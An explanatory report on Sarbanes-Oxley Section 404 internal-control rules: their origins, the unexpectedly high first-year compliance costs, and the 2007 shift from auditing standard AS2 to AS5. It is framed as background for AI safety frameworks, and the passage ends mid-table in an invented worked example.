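# Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404: how the internal control rules changed after their costly first years, and what that suggests for AI safety frameworks

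## What does Section 404 require, and what was it meant to fix?

Section 404 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 governs how companies check their own bookkeeping. It covers nearly every company that files annual reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of listed companies. Section 404(a) requires management to assess each year whether the controls behind the accounts work, and to publish the result. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to check those controls too, although more than half of all companies are now exempt from this requirement. AI developers have recently begun to publish safety frameworks, which set out the model abilities they consider dangerous and the safeguards those abilities require. Section 404 provides more than twenty years of experience with a law that makes firms report on their own safeguards and often makes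 them pay an outsider to check.

### Enron and WorldCom

Enron, a Texas energy company, used partnerships, some of them run by its own chief financial officer, to keep debts off its balance sheet and to book profits on deals that were in effect with itself. It went bankrupt in December 2001. WorldCom, a long-distance telephone company, paid other phone companies to carry its calls, an ordinary running cost, but recorded billions of dollars of those payments as investment in equipment. Because companies spread the cost of an investment over many years, this made WorldCom's profits look far larger than they were. It filed for bankruptcy in July 2002, nine days before the Act became law. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, wrote in *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) that such failures hurt thousands of shareholders and employees.

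At both WorldCom and Enron, senior people gave the orders, but the orders had to go through other people. WorldCom's accountants posted entries of hundreds of millions of dollars without invoices because their superiors told them to, and no routine check stopped the entries. Enron's board let the chief financial officer sit on both sides of the partnership deals, subject to reviews that did little. Punishing executives who lied would not have fixed these weak controls, so Congress required both personal certifications from top officers, one of which carried criminal penalties, and a yearly report on the controls.

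Companies had a duty to have internal controls for 25 years before Section 404. The SEC's *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting and Certification of Disclosure* (2003), the release that put Section 404 into effect, traces the duty to the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, which Congress passed after investigators found companies making secret political and foreign payments. Auditors also looked at controls before 2002, but mostly to plan their own work, testing more transactions where the controls looked poor. Before Section 404 made the state of the controls public, an auditor could find bad controls, work around them, and sign off the accounts, and investors might never hear of it.

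### What an internal control is

If one clerk at a small firm approves suppliers' bills, pays them and records the payments, she can invent a supplier, pay herself and record the money as office cleaning. If someone else records the payments, this theft takes two people, and the second person may also catch honest mistakes. A third person who compares the books with the bank statement every month adds another check against false entries. The 1977 law requires similar controls: managers authorize transactions, staff record them, only authorized people have access to the assets, and someone regularly compares the records with the actual assets.

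Controls of this kind can fail if two employees collude, or if a boss orders both of them to look away, which is roughly what happened at WorldCom. The legal standard allows for such failures because it requires only "reasonable assurance" that the published accounts are reliable. The SEC defines internal control over financial reporting as a process that top officers design or supervise to give that assurance. It includes keeping accurate records, spending only as management and directors have authorized, and preventing or promptly detecting any loss of assets big enough to matter to the accounts.

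Some commenters wanted the definition to include general risk management and corporate governance. The SEC refused because it read Section 404 as a law about financial reporting, it had already heard that even the narrow version would be expensive, and auditors had not traditionally vouched for anything broader. In an example from the release, a fence around a warehouse is normally not a financial reporting control, because a physical count of the stock will reveal any theft and the books will record it. But if management relies only on running stock records, without a count, the fence becomes part of the control system that Section 404 covers.

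### The two halves of Section 404

The U.S. Code's *Management assessment of internal controls* requires each annual report to acknowledge management's responsibility for the controls and assess how effective they were at the end of the fiscal year. Under the SEC's 2003 rules, management must state outright whether the controls are effective; a statement that it knows of no problems is not enough. It must test both the design of the controls and whether they operate in practice, and keep documents that support its conclusion. Asking staff whether a control works is generally not enough by itself. The SEC otherwise left the method to each company because it thought methods should vary between companies.

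Management must also name the framework it used to evaluate its controls. This is nearly always the COSO framework, *Internal Control—Integrated Framework*, which a committee of five accounting and finance bodies published in 1992. COSO divides internal control into five parts: the control environment (roughly, the tone and discipline set by top management), risk assessment, control activities such as having different people approve and record transactions, information and communication, and monitoring. The SEC accepts COSO but doesn't require it. Companies may use any framework that a recognized body wrote after public comment and that is unbiased, complete, relevant and reasonably consistent in its measurements. The SEC named Canadian and English alternatives as suitable. Congress did not have to invent a standard for good controls in 2002 because the profession had published one ten years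 earlier.

Section 404(b) requires the firm that audits a company's accounts to attest to management's assessment of its controls. In practice, the auditor tests the controls and gives its own opinion on them as part of an integrated audit, which covers both the accounts and the controls behind them. The auditor may conclude, after a lot of extra checking, that this year's figures are right, but still find that the company's controls would not reliably have caught an error. Management may not hand its assessment over to the auditor, because the auditor would then be checking its own work.

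### How Section 302 differs

Readers often confuse Section 404 with Section 302, which also mentions controls. Section 302 requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify personally, in every quarterly and annual report, that to their knowledge the report contains no material falsehood and the accounts fairly present the company's condition. They also certify that they are responsible for the controls, have evaluated them, and have told the auditors and the audit committee about serious control failings and any fraud, material or not, by managers or by employees with a significant role in the controls.

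Section 302 requires an officer to sign a certification four times a year, with no outside check on what the officer says about controls. Section 404 requires a yearly assessment backed by evidence and, at companies subject to 404(b), an auditor's own examination of the controls. Section 906 requires a separate certification that carries criminal penalties.

Management builds and assesses the controls. The audit committee, a group of directors, oversees financial reporting for the board. At listed companies, it also hires and supervises the auditor. The auditor answers to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit that the Act created to register audit firms, inspect their work, write audit standards and punish violations. Before 2002, the accounting profession largely set its own standards. The SEC writes the rules for companies and supervises the PCAOB, including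 its standards and budget, so managers and auditors get their instructions from different bodies.

### Material weakness, significant deficiency, restatement

A material weakness is a flaw in controls that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will not be prevented or caught in time. A fact is legally material if a reasonable investor would probably have thought it significant. Under the older wording of the 2003 rules, the test was whether the controls had cut the risk of an undetected material misstatement to "a relatively low level". Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the current audit standard, auditors can skip testing a control if its failure would not create a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement.

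A significant deficiency is less severe than a material weakness but still important enough to report to the audit committee. The company does not have to disclose it to investors. However, the SEC warned that several significant deficiencies can together amount to a material weakness, so how a company and its auditor classify their findings can affect what investors learn.

A company with even one material weakness must disclose it and report that its internal control is not effective, however sound its other controls are. The rules allow no rating in between. All the commenters who addressed the point in 2003 supported this threshold.

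A company can have a material weakness without any actual error in its accounts. The small firm with one all-powerful clerk may have one even if she is honest and every payment in the year was genuine. A restatement, by contrast, corrects an error in accounts the company has already published. Many companies with a material weakness never restate, and some companies restate accounts from years in which they had called their controls effective.

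### Who owes what today

How much of Section 404 applies to a company depends mainly on its public float (the market value of the shares held by outside investors) and, since 2020, on its revenue. GAO listed the thresholds below in June 2025. The proportions of companies come from the SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), which counts companies by the status they reported for 2024.

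| Size class | Which companies | Management's report, 404(a) | Auditor attestation, 404(b) | Share of companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large accelerated filer | Public float of $700 million or more | Yes | Yes | 35.4% |
| Accelerated filer | Float of $75 million to under $700 million, and revenue of $100 million or more | Yes | Yes, unless also an emerging growth company | 12.7% |
| Non-accelerated filer | Float under $75 million; or float under $700 million and revenue under $100 million | Yes | No | 51.9% |
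| Emerging growth company | Newly listed, revenue under $1.235 billion, for up to five years | Yes | No | 22.5%, already counted in the two rows above |

With emerging growth companies excluded from the accelerated class, about 46 percent of companies need an auditor's attestation, and they hold about 99 percent of total public float. To keep companies from switching classes every year, the rules set lower thresholds for leaving a class than for entering it. A large accelerated filer keeps that status until its float drops below $560 million. An accelerated filer keeps its status until its float drops below $60 million or its revenue is low enough to disqualify it.

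### Timeline

Most of these dates come from the history of the rules in the SEC's 2026 release.

- **July 30, 2002:** The Sarbanes-Oxley Act becomes law.
- **August 29, 2002:** The SEC's rules on officers' certifications under Section 302 take effect.
- **June 5, 2003:** The SEC adopts its rules under Section 404.
- **February 2004:** The SEC postpones the first compliance dates.
- **March 2004:** The PCAOB adopts AS2, its first standard for auditing internal control.
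- **November 2004:** Section 404 begins to bind companies with a public float of $75 million or more.
- **December 2005:** The SEC creates the large accelerated filer class, with its line at $700 million.
- **Mid-2007:** The PCAOB replaces AS2 with the risk-based AS5, and the SEC issues guidance for management.
- **December 2007:** Smaller companies begin to file management's report, while the SEC goes on postponing their auditor attestation.
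- **July 21, 2010:** The Dodd-Frank Act permanently exempts non-accelerated filers from auditor attestation.
- **April 2011:** SEC staff study companies with a float of $75 million to $250 million and recommend no further exemption.
- **April 2012:** The JOBS Act exempts emerging growth companies.
- **March 12, 2020:** The SEC adds the revenue test, which exempts more low-revenue companies.
- **May 19, 2026:** The SEC proposes to keep auditor attestation only for companies with a float of $2 billion or more and at least five years of reporting.

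## Why did the first years cost so much more than expected?

When the SEC adopted its Section 404 rules in June 2003, it expected them to cost the average company about $91,000 a year. In early 2005, as large companies finished their first reports, a survey of 217 of them found an average cost of $4.36 million. The forecast and the survey covered different companies, years and costs, so the SEC's error was smaller than the nearly fiftyfold gap between the two figures, but it was still large. Part of it came from an audit standard that called for a great deal of testing, and part from auditors who applied that standard mechanically. Many companies had also neglected their controls for years and now had to repair them on a deadline.

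### What the forecast and the survey counted

The SEC (2003) based its forecast on hours of work, assuming that each annual report would take an average of 383 extra hours. It assumed that company staff would do about three quarters of the work at $200 an hour and outside professionals the rest at $300. Across about 13,600 annual reports, plus a small amount for quarterly reports, this came to $1.24 billion a year. In an accompanying paper, the SEC (2003) split the $91,000 per company into $55,647 of staff time and $35,286 of outside fees. The SEC got its estimates of hours from several companies, accounting firms and trade associations, and admitted that it had "limited data".

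The SEC's $91,000 forecast is an average over three years. The SEC assumed that the work would drop by 75 percent after the first year, which implies a first-year cost of about twice the average, or roughly $180,000. The forecast is also an average over companies of every size, about 2,500 of which had total assets of $5 million or less. The SEC expected companies with under $100 million in revenue to need only about 100 hours, and it had received estimates of thousands of hours for some large companies.

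The forecast left out the auditor's fee. The SEC reasoned that the Act required the auditor's attestation and that the PCAOB would decide what it involved. Commenters had already warned that this fee might be substantial. The SEC's *Order Approving Proposed Auditing Standard No. 2* (2004), issued a year later, contains no estimate either, although companies that commented generally opposed the standard and complained about its cost. Accounting firms, which stood to earn the fees, generally supported it.

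The $4.36 million figure comes from a survey by Financial Executives International (FEI), which Insurance & Technology's *Compliance Sticker Shock* describes as a networking and advocacy group for financial professionals. Many FEI members had to do the compliance work and would have liked the rules eased. The 217 companies surveyed had average revenues of $5 billion. According to Accounting Today's *FEI survey SOX 404 compliance costs up 39 percent*, they spent an average of $1.34 million on internal costs and $1.72 million on consultants, software and other vendors, which leaves about $1.3 million for their auditors.

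| | SEC forecast, 2003 | FEI survey, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | All that file annual reports, about 13,600 filings | 217, with average revenue of $5 billion |
| Period | Average of the first three years | First year only |
| Auditor's fee | Left out | Included, about $1.3 million |
| Hours per company | About 400 | Nearly 27,000 |
| Cost per company | $91,000 | $4.36 million |

Excluding the auditor's fee, the surveyed companies spent about $3.1 million each, against a forecast of roughly $180,000 for the first year. Company size explains much of the difference but not all of it. The forecast implied a first-year total of about $2.5 billion for all companies in the country combined, and some 800 large companies spending $3.1 million each would have used up that amount. The gap in hours may be even wider than the gap in dollars. At the SEC's rate of $200 an hour, 27,000 hours would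 cost $5.4 million, more than the companies reported spending on everything, so they must have valued the time at a lower rate.

Companies also underestimated their own costs. Euromoney's *Survey finds SOx compliance costs exceed estimates* compares the $4.36 million with the $3.14 million that companies expected when FEI asked them in July 2004. Their estimate was more than a quarter too low, even though the PCAOB had already published AS2 and the SEC had approved it. Companies could not easily tell from the rules how strictly auditors would apply them or how bad their own controls would turn out to be.

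The largest accounting firms, which were paid for the audits, commissioned a rival survey of a sample of Fortune 1000 companies from the consultancy Charles River Associates. The PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Auditing Standard No. 2* (2005) cites the survey's forecast that total costs would fall by 46 percent in the second year. The SEC did not conduct its own survey of companies' costs until 2008 and 2009.

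### What AS2 asked of auditors

Auditing Standard No. 2 (AS2), reproduced in full in the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule on Auditing Standard No. 2* (2004), required the auditor to give two opinions on controls. The auditor had to examine how management had reached its conclusion to judge whether its assessment was fair, and test the controls directly to judge whether they worked.

Requiring two opinions probably added more cost for management than for the auditor. AS2 states that the auditor needs the same evidence, and so does the same work, whether the opinion is on management's assessment or directly on the controls. But if a company had not supported its assessment with sufficient evidence, including documents, the auditor had to decline to give any opinion. A company that wanted a clean report therefore had to compile enough evidence to satisfy its auditor.

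AS2 also set a low bar for what counted as a failure. A material weakness left "more than a remote likelihood" that a material misstatement would not be prevented or detected. The PCAOB took "remote" from an existing accounting rule on uncertain losses, where it means the chance is slight. A significant deficiency required the same small likelihood, but the misstatement only had to be "more than inconsequential", meaning that a reasonable person could not dismiss it as clearly immaterial. Auditors did not have to search for these lesser flaws, but they had to grade every flaw they found, so each failed test could lead to more analysis.

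Under AS2, auditors had to examine an account if it was significant, meaning there was more than a remote likelihood that it could contain a material misstatement. They had to judge this without giving any credit for the controls around the account. The standard gives the example of a company that rarely buys or sells buildings and equipment, where the risk of error is low. An auditor reviewing only the financial statements might check those balances directly and skip the controls, but under AS2 the account was significant simply because it was large.

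For each significant account, the auditor then had to identify the claims that mattered, such as that the assets exist, nothing is left out and the values are right. Every year it needed new evidence that the controls behind each of those claims worked, even if they had worked the year before. Companies with several divisions could require more of this work, because the auditor had to consider each division's accounts separately if the divisions had their own management and accounting processes. An appendix directed auditors to rank a company's locations by financial importance and by risk when deciding where to test.

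AS2 also required a walkthrough of every major class of transactions, in which the auditor followed one transaction from its start, through the company's systems, to the published accounts. A retailer with both shops and a website could need two walkthroughs, one for each kind of sale. The auditor was supposed to look at the documents and computer systems that staff actually used, and to ask staff what they did when they found an error and whether anyone had told them to override the controls. The last question could have helped to expose the fraud at WorldCom. But walkthroughs took experienced people, and AS2 said that the auditor should do them personally.

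Finally, the standard limited how much the outside auditor could rely on other people's testing. Many large companies employ internal auditors, who check controls for management and the board. The outside auditor could use their work, but its own work had to provide the "principal evidence" for its opinion. It also could not use other people's tests to reduce its own work on the control environment, the first of COSO's five parts. As a result, a company could end up paying for a second check of a control that someone competent and reasonably independent of the area had already tested.

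### What the regulators found in 2005

On April 13, 2005, the SEC held a public roundtable on the first year with companies, auditors and investors. Most participants supported the aims of Section 404, but most also complained about the cost. Some said that auditors had not concentrated on the riskier controls. A month later, the PCAOB conceded in its policy statement that it had done no detailed analysis, but said the costs so far were plainly "too high". It criticized auditors for using standard checklists that had little to do with the client's own risks, and for sending junior staff to spend "endless hours" testing routine processes.

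The PCAOB told auditors to combine the audit of controls with the audit of the accounts, so that one set of tests could serve both. It also told them to start with the controls that cover the whole company and work down only to the accounts and processes where a material misstatement was a real possibility. An auditor that started with individual transactions might test hundreds of controls before learning that most didn't matter. In the same month, the SEC and its staff issued guidance that emphasized reasonable assurance and risk-based assessment by management.

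In its November 2005 *Report on the Initial Implementation of Auditing Standard No. 2*, the PCAOB said that auditors had run two separate, parallel audits in most of the engagements its inspectors reviewed. Most auditors had worked from the bottom up, and most had tested low-risk and high-risk areas in much the same way. Even those who spent a lot of time on company-wide controls mostly did not change their detailed testing in response to what they found.

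The extra testing did not reliably make audits better. Several teams did too little testing of the controls over the notes and other disclosures in the accounts, where the risk of fraud or error is relatively high. When auditors found a flaw late in the year, some accepted management's word that another control made up for it, without testing that control. Some teams used a different transaction for each step of a walkthrough, and a number of them missed the handovers between steps, where misstatements are more likely.

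Some of the reasons were mundane. The PCAOB's 2003 draft of AS2 had sorted controls into three categories, according to how far auditors could rely on other people's testing. The final version replaced these with a more flexible approach, but most of the audit firms' manuals in 2004 still used similar categories. Other auditors tried to measure "principal evidence" by quantity, although the PCAOB considered quality more important. Nine firms had also jointly written a scheme for grading control failures, with terms such as "gross exposure" and "upper limit deviation rate". The scheme made teams more consistent, but inspectors thought it might also have pushed them toward simple numerical cutoffs.

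The PCAOB's evidence is limited because inspectors looked at parts of a limited selection of audits, most of which were finished before the May guidance came out. The PCAOB was also reviewing the effects of its own standard, so it had a reason to blame how auditors applied AS2 rather than AS2 itself. It insisted that AS2 had always allowed a risk-based audit, which seems only partly right. Auditors could do less testing in low-risk areas, but AS2 still required evidence every year on every relevant claim in every significant account, and it defined "significant" broadly.

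The same is true of how weaknesses were graded. The PCAOB explained that "more than remote" meant "at least reasonably possible", which is close to the wording auditors use today. Some auditors may have read the phrase more strictly, but the PCAOB had only anecdotal claims that they did.

### Causes outside the standard

The timetable made compliance harder. In its 2006 report on smaller companies, GAO noted that the PCAOB issued AS2 more than eight months after the SEC's rules, partway through the first year in which large companies had to comply. The SEC approved AS2 on June 17, 2004, five months before the first fiscal years it covered ended. PCAOB staff published answers to auditors' questions in June, October and November of 2004, and again in January 2005, when companies with calendar years had already closed their books. Many companies finished their assessments late, and their auditors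 had to plan the audit before the company had settled on its controls. In the PCAOB's view, this was largely why most auditors had not combined the audit of internal control with the audit of the financial statements.

Managers had even less help than auditors. For years after 2003, the SEC gave them no detailed guidance on how to carry out the assessment. It proposed such guidance in December 2006 and issued it in June 2007, according to its *Amendments to Rules Regarding Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2007). Until then, the fullest official instructions for testing controls were those written for auditors. Companies probably borrowed from them, and the PCAOB's inspectors observed that many companies had built their assessments from the bottom up, just as their auditors did.

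Companies also had overdue work to do on their controls. GAO found that many documented their controls for the first time in 2004. Few companies, especially among the smaller ones, had used the COSO framework before. Documenting controls and fixing those that should already have worked were both one-off costs. It is debatable whether the cost of repairs belongs to Section 404, since the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 already required them. The surveys included it because the new law made companies pay it.

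Fear also gave auditors a reason to prefer too much testing to too little. Arthur Andersen, which had audited both Enron and WorldCom, collapsed in 2002 after prosecutors charged it with obstructing justice, and the surviving firms faced a new regulator, the PCAOB, that would inspect their files. At the 2005 roundtable, some participants warned that inspections focused on technical compliance could encourage checklists. The PCAOB promised not to second-guess judgments made in good faith. It is hard to tell how much extra testing came from fear of lawsuits. GAO listed legal risk and the new oversight among the possible reasons for higher audit fees, but it did not estimate how much either added.

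There is better evidence that fear damaged the relationship between companies and auditors. Under AS2, a material misstatement found by the auditor was a "strong indicator" of a material weakness. Some companies concluded that it was dangerous to show their auditor an unfinished draft, and some auditors stopped giving advice on accounting questions because they feared losing their independence. The PCAOB's staff said in 2004 that companies should share drafts, and had to repeat the point in 2005. In GAO's survey of 158 smaller companies, nearly 69 percent said the Act's independence rules had reduced the advice they received from their auditor.

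One executive told GAO that the accounting rules for stock options were too complex for his staff. He found it easier to let the auditor correct the mistakes and report a material weakness.

### Which causes the evidence can separate

The best evidence on one-off costs comes from the next two years, when AS2 was still in force. PLANSPONSOR's *SOX Compliance Costs Less in Second Year* (2006) reports that the average cost in FEI's survey fell to $3.8 million in fiscal 2005, a drop of 16.3 percent by FEI's count. The SEC had assumed a drop of 75 percent, and the audit firms' survey had predicted 46 percent. Spending on consultants and software fell most, by 22.7 percent, as one would expect if companies had finished their first round of documentation. Auditors' fees for the controls work fell by 13 percent.

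In fiscal 2006 the average fell again, to $2.9 million, about a third below the first year. One-off work and learning together therefore explain perhaps a third of the first-year cost. This estimate is rough because the samples changed from year to year. The companies in the third survey were larger, with average revenues of $6.8 billion, so the true decline may have been somewhat steeper.

Some GAO data help separate the effect of Section 404 from the general rise in audit fees after Enron. GAO looked at public companies with a market value of $75 million or less, most of which did not yet have to comply. The 66 that had complied paid their auditors a median of $1.14 for every $100 of revenue, 35 cents more than those that had not. Both groups faced the same nervous auditors and the same new regulator, so the difference probably reflects Section 404. But the group that complied was small,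 and some of its members had chosen to comply early. GAO also could not isolate the cost of the controls work, because companies report a single fee for auditing both their accounts and their controls.

The fee was only part of what small companies paid. GAO surveyed companies that had already complied and had market values of up to $700 million and revenues of up to $100 million. Of the 27 percent that replied, 81 percent had hired a second accounting firm or a consultant to help, paying from $3,000 to more than $1.4 million. Almost half said they had postponed or canceled improvements to their operations. Relative to revenue, the burden was much heavier than at large companies.

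Every audit of controls in these years followed AS2, so nobody could separate the effects of the standard's wording from the effects of how auditors applied it. GAO leaned toward application as the cause, judging that many, if not most, of the significant problems at larger companies came from how people had implemented Section 404 rather than from the COSO framework. That finding does not settle whether AS2 was at fault. In April 2006, GAO recommended that the SEC decide whether managers needed more guidance and work with the PCAOB to make the rules for managers and auditors match. The two regulators planned a second roundtable for that May.

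The years after the 2005 guidance offer a partial test of whether auditors had simply misread a flexible standard. If they had, clearer instructions should have lowered their fees. The second year was too early to tell. David Richards, president of the Institute of Internal Auditors, said in Accounting Today's *Auditors, issuers struggle with 404* that the SEC's guidance came in mid-2005, too late for many companies that had already begun work to change their approach. By fiscal 2006, the May 2005 guidance had been out for well over a year. Financial Executives International's *FEI Survey* reports that total costs fell by 23 percent that year, while auditors' fees were "virtually unchanged".

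## What did the regulators change in 2007?

The 2005 guidance left AS2 in place. In May 2006 the PCAOB decided to amend it. The PCAOB proposed a replacement that December and adopted it on May 24, 2007, as Auditing Standard No. 5 (AS5). The SEC approved AS5 in July, and it became mandatory for fiscal years ending on or after November 15, 2007. The SEC also wrote guidance for managers.

According to the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007), the board wanted auditors to find more material weaknesses before they led to wrong accounts, and to drop procedures that an effective audit did not need. The new standard kept much of AS2, including the requirement to test controls every year and the rule that a single material weakness meant an adverse opinion. The main change was to give auditors far more freedom to decide how much evidence they needed and where to look for it.

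### How an audit under AS5 works

Under AS5, auditors reason from the published accounts down to individual controls, though they may do the fieldwork in a different order.

The auditor first considers where a material error or fraud could get into the accounts as a whole. It uses the same measure of materiality as in the audit of the accounts, because some auditors had read AS2 as requiring them to look for flaws that put smaller amounts at risk. It also considers the fraud risks it has already identified for that audit.

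Next the auditor looks at company-wide controls, which AS5 calls entity-level controls. It must always evaluate the control environment and the process for closing the books at the end of the period. The more precise the other company-wide controls are, the more detailed testing they can replace. At the tool importer, an ethics code makes misstatements less likely, but only indirectly. An internal audit team that checks whether branches count their stock gives some assurance about the counts, so the auditor can test fewer of them. A head-office accountant who compares each branch's payroll with its budget every month, and follows up even small differences, may catch any material payroll error. If so, the auditor does not need to test other controls over that risk.

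The auditor then picks out the significant accounts and their relevant assertions, which are the claims built into an account that could be materially wrong. For the importer's stock, these might be that the tools exist and that the books do not overvalue them. The PCAOB lists nine risk factors for this step, including size, exposure to fraud, complicated accounting, dealings with related parties and changes since the previous year. AS5 kept AS2's demanding requirement that the auditor judge whether an account is significant as if the company had no controls.

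For each relevant assertion, the auditor works out what could go wrong and where in the process. It then chooses controls to test that together address those risks. If two controls address the same risk, it can usually test only one.

The auditor first tests a control's design, meaning whether it would work if a competent person with the right authority carried it out as intended, and then tests whether it works in practice. AS5 ranks four kinds of test from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them, inspecting documents, and repeating the control. Asking staff is never enough on its own to show that a control works, although it may be enough to confirm that nothing has changed since a test earlier in the year.

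The auditor needs more evidence when a control is more likely to fail and when its failure is more likely to amount to a material weakness. If the importer relies on a new employee to estimate how much of its stock is obsolete, that control needs much more testing than a stable computer program that adds up invoices. AS5 sets no sample sizes, and the PCAOB rejected commenters' requests for them.

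Finally, the auditor grades every flaw it has noticed by whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss a misstatement and by how large that misstatement could be. Another control can make up for the flaw only if it is precise enough to catch a material misstatement.

### Which changes had force

| Subject | AS2 (2004) | AS5 (2007) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions on controls | One on management's assessment, one on the controls | One, on the controls | Simpler reports, same tests |
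| Management's process | Auditor must evaluate it | No such duty | Large for companies |
| Several sites | Full tests at every financially significant site, and tests over a "large portion" of the company | Attention in proportion to risk | Large |
| Other people's work | Auditor's own work must be the principal evidence | Limits depend on risk and on who did the work | Large where internal audit is good |
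| Earlier years | Fresh evidence every year | Fresh evidence every year, but sometimes much less | Moderate |
| Walkthroughs | One for each major class of transactions | Optional if other work meets the same objectives | Moderate |
| Material weakness | "More than a remote likelihood" | "Reasonable possibility" | Wording |
| Significant deficiency | Defined by likelihood and size of a possible error | Defined by whether it merits the overseers' attention | Mostly wording |
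| Smaller companies | Pointed to COSO's advice | Notes on tailoring throughout | Mostly permission |

Dropping one of the two opinions saved auditors little work by itself, since AS2 required the same testing for both. The larger change was that auditors no longer had to evaluate how management had reached its conclusion. The text of AS2 in the SEC's *PCAOB Rulemaking* (2004) lists eight elements of management's process for the auditor to check, from the choice of controls to the evaluation of the findings. Under AS2, poor documentation of how controls were designed was itself a control deficiency. Commenters complained that managers, too, were treating AS2 as their unofficial manual.

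AS5 dropped the auditor's opinion on management's assessment and kept the opinion on the controls themselves. Some commenters wanted the reverse, because Section 404(b) refers to attesting to management's assessment. Their approach would have reduced the auditor's work much more than AS5 did. The PCAOB replied that Section 103 of the Act requires its standard to include testing of the controls, which makes the commenters' reading hard to defend. The SEC added in its approval order, *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Order Approving Proposed Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007), that an auditor who looked only at what management had done might not learn whether management was right.

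AS5 also removed the rule that the auditor's own work must supply the "principal evidence". Auditors could use tests by any company staff, or by outsiders working for management or the audit committee, if those people were competent and objective enough. Auditors had to do more of the work themselves where the risk was higher, and they could use little or none of anyone else's work on controls against specific frauds. The American Bankers Association and the Biotechnology Industry Organization wanted the SEC to require auditors to use other people's work when it was competent and reliable. The SEC left the choice to the auditor, so a company could still pay for the same test twice.

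The longest argument about relying on earlier years' audit work was over rotation, which would let auditors test some controls only every second or third year. Many companies wanted rotation at least for low-risk controls, and some commenters wanted it for all controls. Many investors said they would oppose it. The PCAOB rejected it because control tests are the sole basis for the opinion on controls that the Act requires every year, whereas in an audit of the accounts they only support other work, such as checking balances directly. Even an unchanged control may also have stopped working since it was last tested.

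The PCAOB let auditors build on past results. If a low-risk control worked last year and nothing relevant has changed, one walkthrough may now be enough. Automated controls can need even less testing. If the controls over software changes still work, and the auditor confirms that the program has not changed since its last test, the auditor need not repeat that test for some time. Auditors must vary their tests from year to year so that the company cannot predict them.

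The PCAOB's draft standard required a walkthrough of each significant process, whereas AS2 had required one for each major class of transactions. Companies and auditors disagreed among themselves about whether this would save effort. A few commenters thought it would harm audits, and many wanted no requirement at all. The board decided that some auditors had been doing walkthroughs to satisfy the rule without learning what they were supposed to learn. The final version names four objectives, including understanding how transactions flow and finding the points where a material misstatement could arise. Auditors can meet these objectives without a walkthrough, but they must do the work themselves or directly supervise whoever does it.

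### Which changes were mainly wording

The new definition of a material weakness did not move the threshold. The PCAOB conceded that "reasonable possibility" and "more than remote" describe the same likelihood, and said it had changed the words only to prevent misreadings. Commenters disagreed about whether the new wording would reduce work.

Under the new definition, a flaw is a significant deficiency if it deserves the attention of those who oversee the company's reporting, with no test of likelihood. This gives auditors more discretion, but they must still grade the flaws they notice and report significant deficiencies to the audit committee.

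The PCAOB also rewrote its list of warning signs, which the draft had called "strong indicators" of a material weakness. AS5 calls them just "indicators" and names four main ones:

- fraud of any size by senior management
- a restatement to correct a material misstatement
- a material misstatement that the auditor found and the company's controls would have missed
- ineffective oversight by the audit committee

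A few commenters had said that AS2's list of signs of a material weakness made auditors overlook weaknesses not on it. At least one wanted several of the signs to always count as material weaknesses. The board left the decision to the auditor's judgment and warned against using the list as a checklist.

For smaller companies, AS5 mostly lets auditors adapt the audit. A company with three people in its accounts department may be unable to give every task to a different person, so the auditor should consider whether other controls do the same job. If the company keeps few formal records, asking staff and watching them work may provide enough evidence. But AS5 does not specify how much smaller the audit should be, or define a small company by size. Some commenters pointed out that the features that simplify an audit can also be risks. A chief executive involved in every transaction may spot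 errors quickly, but can also override the controls more easily.

### The SEC's guidance to managers

The SEC's guidance, which it developed alongside AS5, rests on two principles. Management should consider whether its controls adequately address the risk of a material misstatement, and it should gather more evidence where the risk is higher. The guidance was voluntary, but the SEC amended its rules so that an evaluation following it would satisfy management's duty to evaluate controls. Managers could now defend their methods by citing the SEC's guidance, and no longer had to imitate the audit.

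Managers can also often do less testing than auditors, who come from outside and need their own evidence. Managers work with the controls every day, and they may rely on staff assessing their own work and on the company's regular monitoring, provided that the monitoring works.

The PCAOB received 175 comment letters on its draft audit standard, and many commenters wanted it and the SEC's guidance to match more closely. Some wanted the same definitions, some wanted the same scope and testing, and a few wanted the audit standard to refer to the SEC's guidance and add nothing. The two regulators agreed on shared definitions of material weakness and significant deficiency, the same indicators, and the same description of company-wide controls, but kept separate instructions for management and auditors.

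The shared definition of a material weakness covers quarterly accounts as well as annual ones. Most commenters who raised this point wanted quarterly accounts left out. They said that including them caused confusion about the scope of the audit and made flaws harder to grade, particularly as neither the SEC nor the body that sets US accounting rules had given guidance on what is material in a quarter. Under the SEC's approach, managers can plan their work around annual figures, but if they find a flaw that could lead to a material error in a quarterly report, they must disclose it and cannot call the controls effective.

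### An illustration: one company, two standards

This example and its numbers are invented. The tool importer has 20 sites and revenue of $1 billion, and its auditor treats an error of $5 million as material. Four large sites bring in $650 million in total, and ten medium sites bring in $34 million each. One site is a currency desk, which buys foreign money to pay suppliers and brings in $6 million. The five smallest sites bring in $4 million in total. Each large or medium site has 40 controls over the significant accounts, and head office runs 12 company-wide controls.

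The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 2* (AS2) required the auditor to test controls over every relevant assertion for the significant accounts at each financially significant site. An appendix added that tests of company-wide controls could not replace testing over "a large portion" of the company's operations or financial position, but it gave no percentage. Suppose the auditor settles on 75 percent of revenue. The four large sites supply only 65 percent, so the auditor adds three medium sites to reach just over 75 percent and relies on the company-wide controls for the other seven. The auditor also visits the currency desk to test eight controls over trading, because AS2 singled out currency trading as a business that can be small but risky. The auditor can ignore the five smallest sites, because together they could not cause a material error.

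Under AS5, the auditor starts by assessing risk. One medium site changed its accounting system during the year and had errors the year before, while the other nine are routine. At each site, 16 of the 40 controls cover payroll and ordinary payments, which head office compares with budgets closely enough to catch errors far below $5 million. The auditor therefore tests the other 24 controls at the four large sites and at the medium site that changed systems. It relies on company-wide controls for the nine routine sites and treats the currency desk and the smallest sites as before.

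| Part of the company | Revenue | Under AS2 | Under AS5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 large sites | $650 million | 4 visited, 160 controls | 4 visited, 96 controls |
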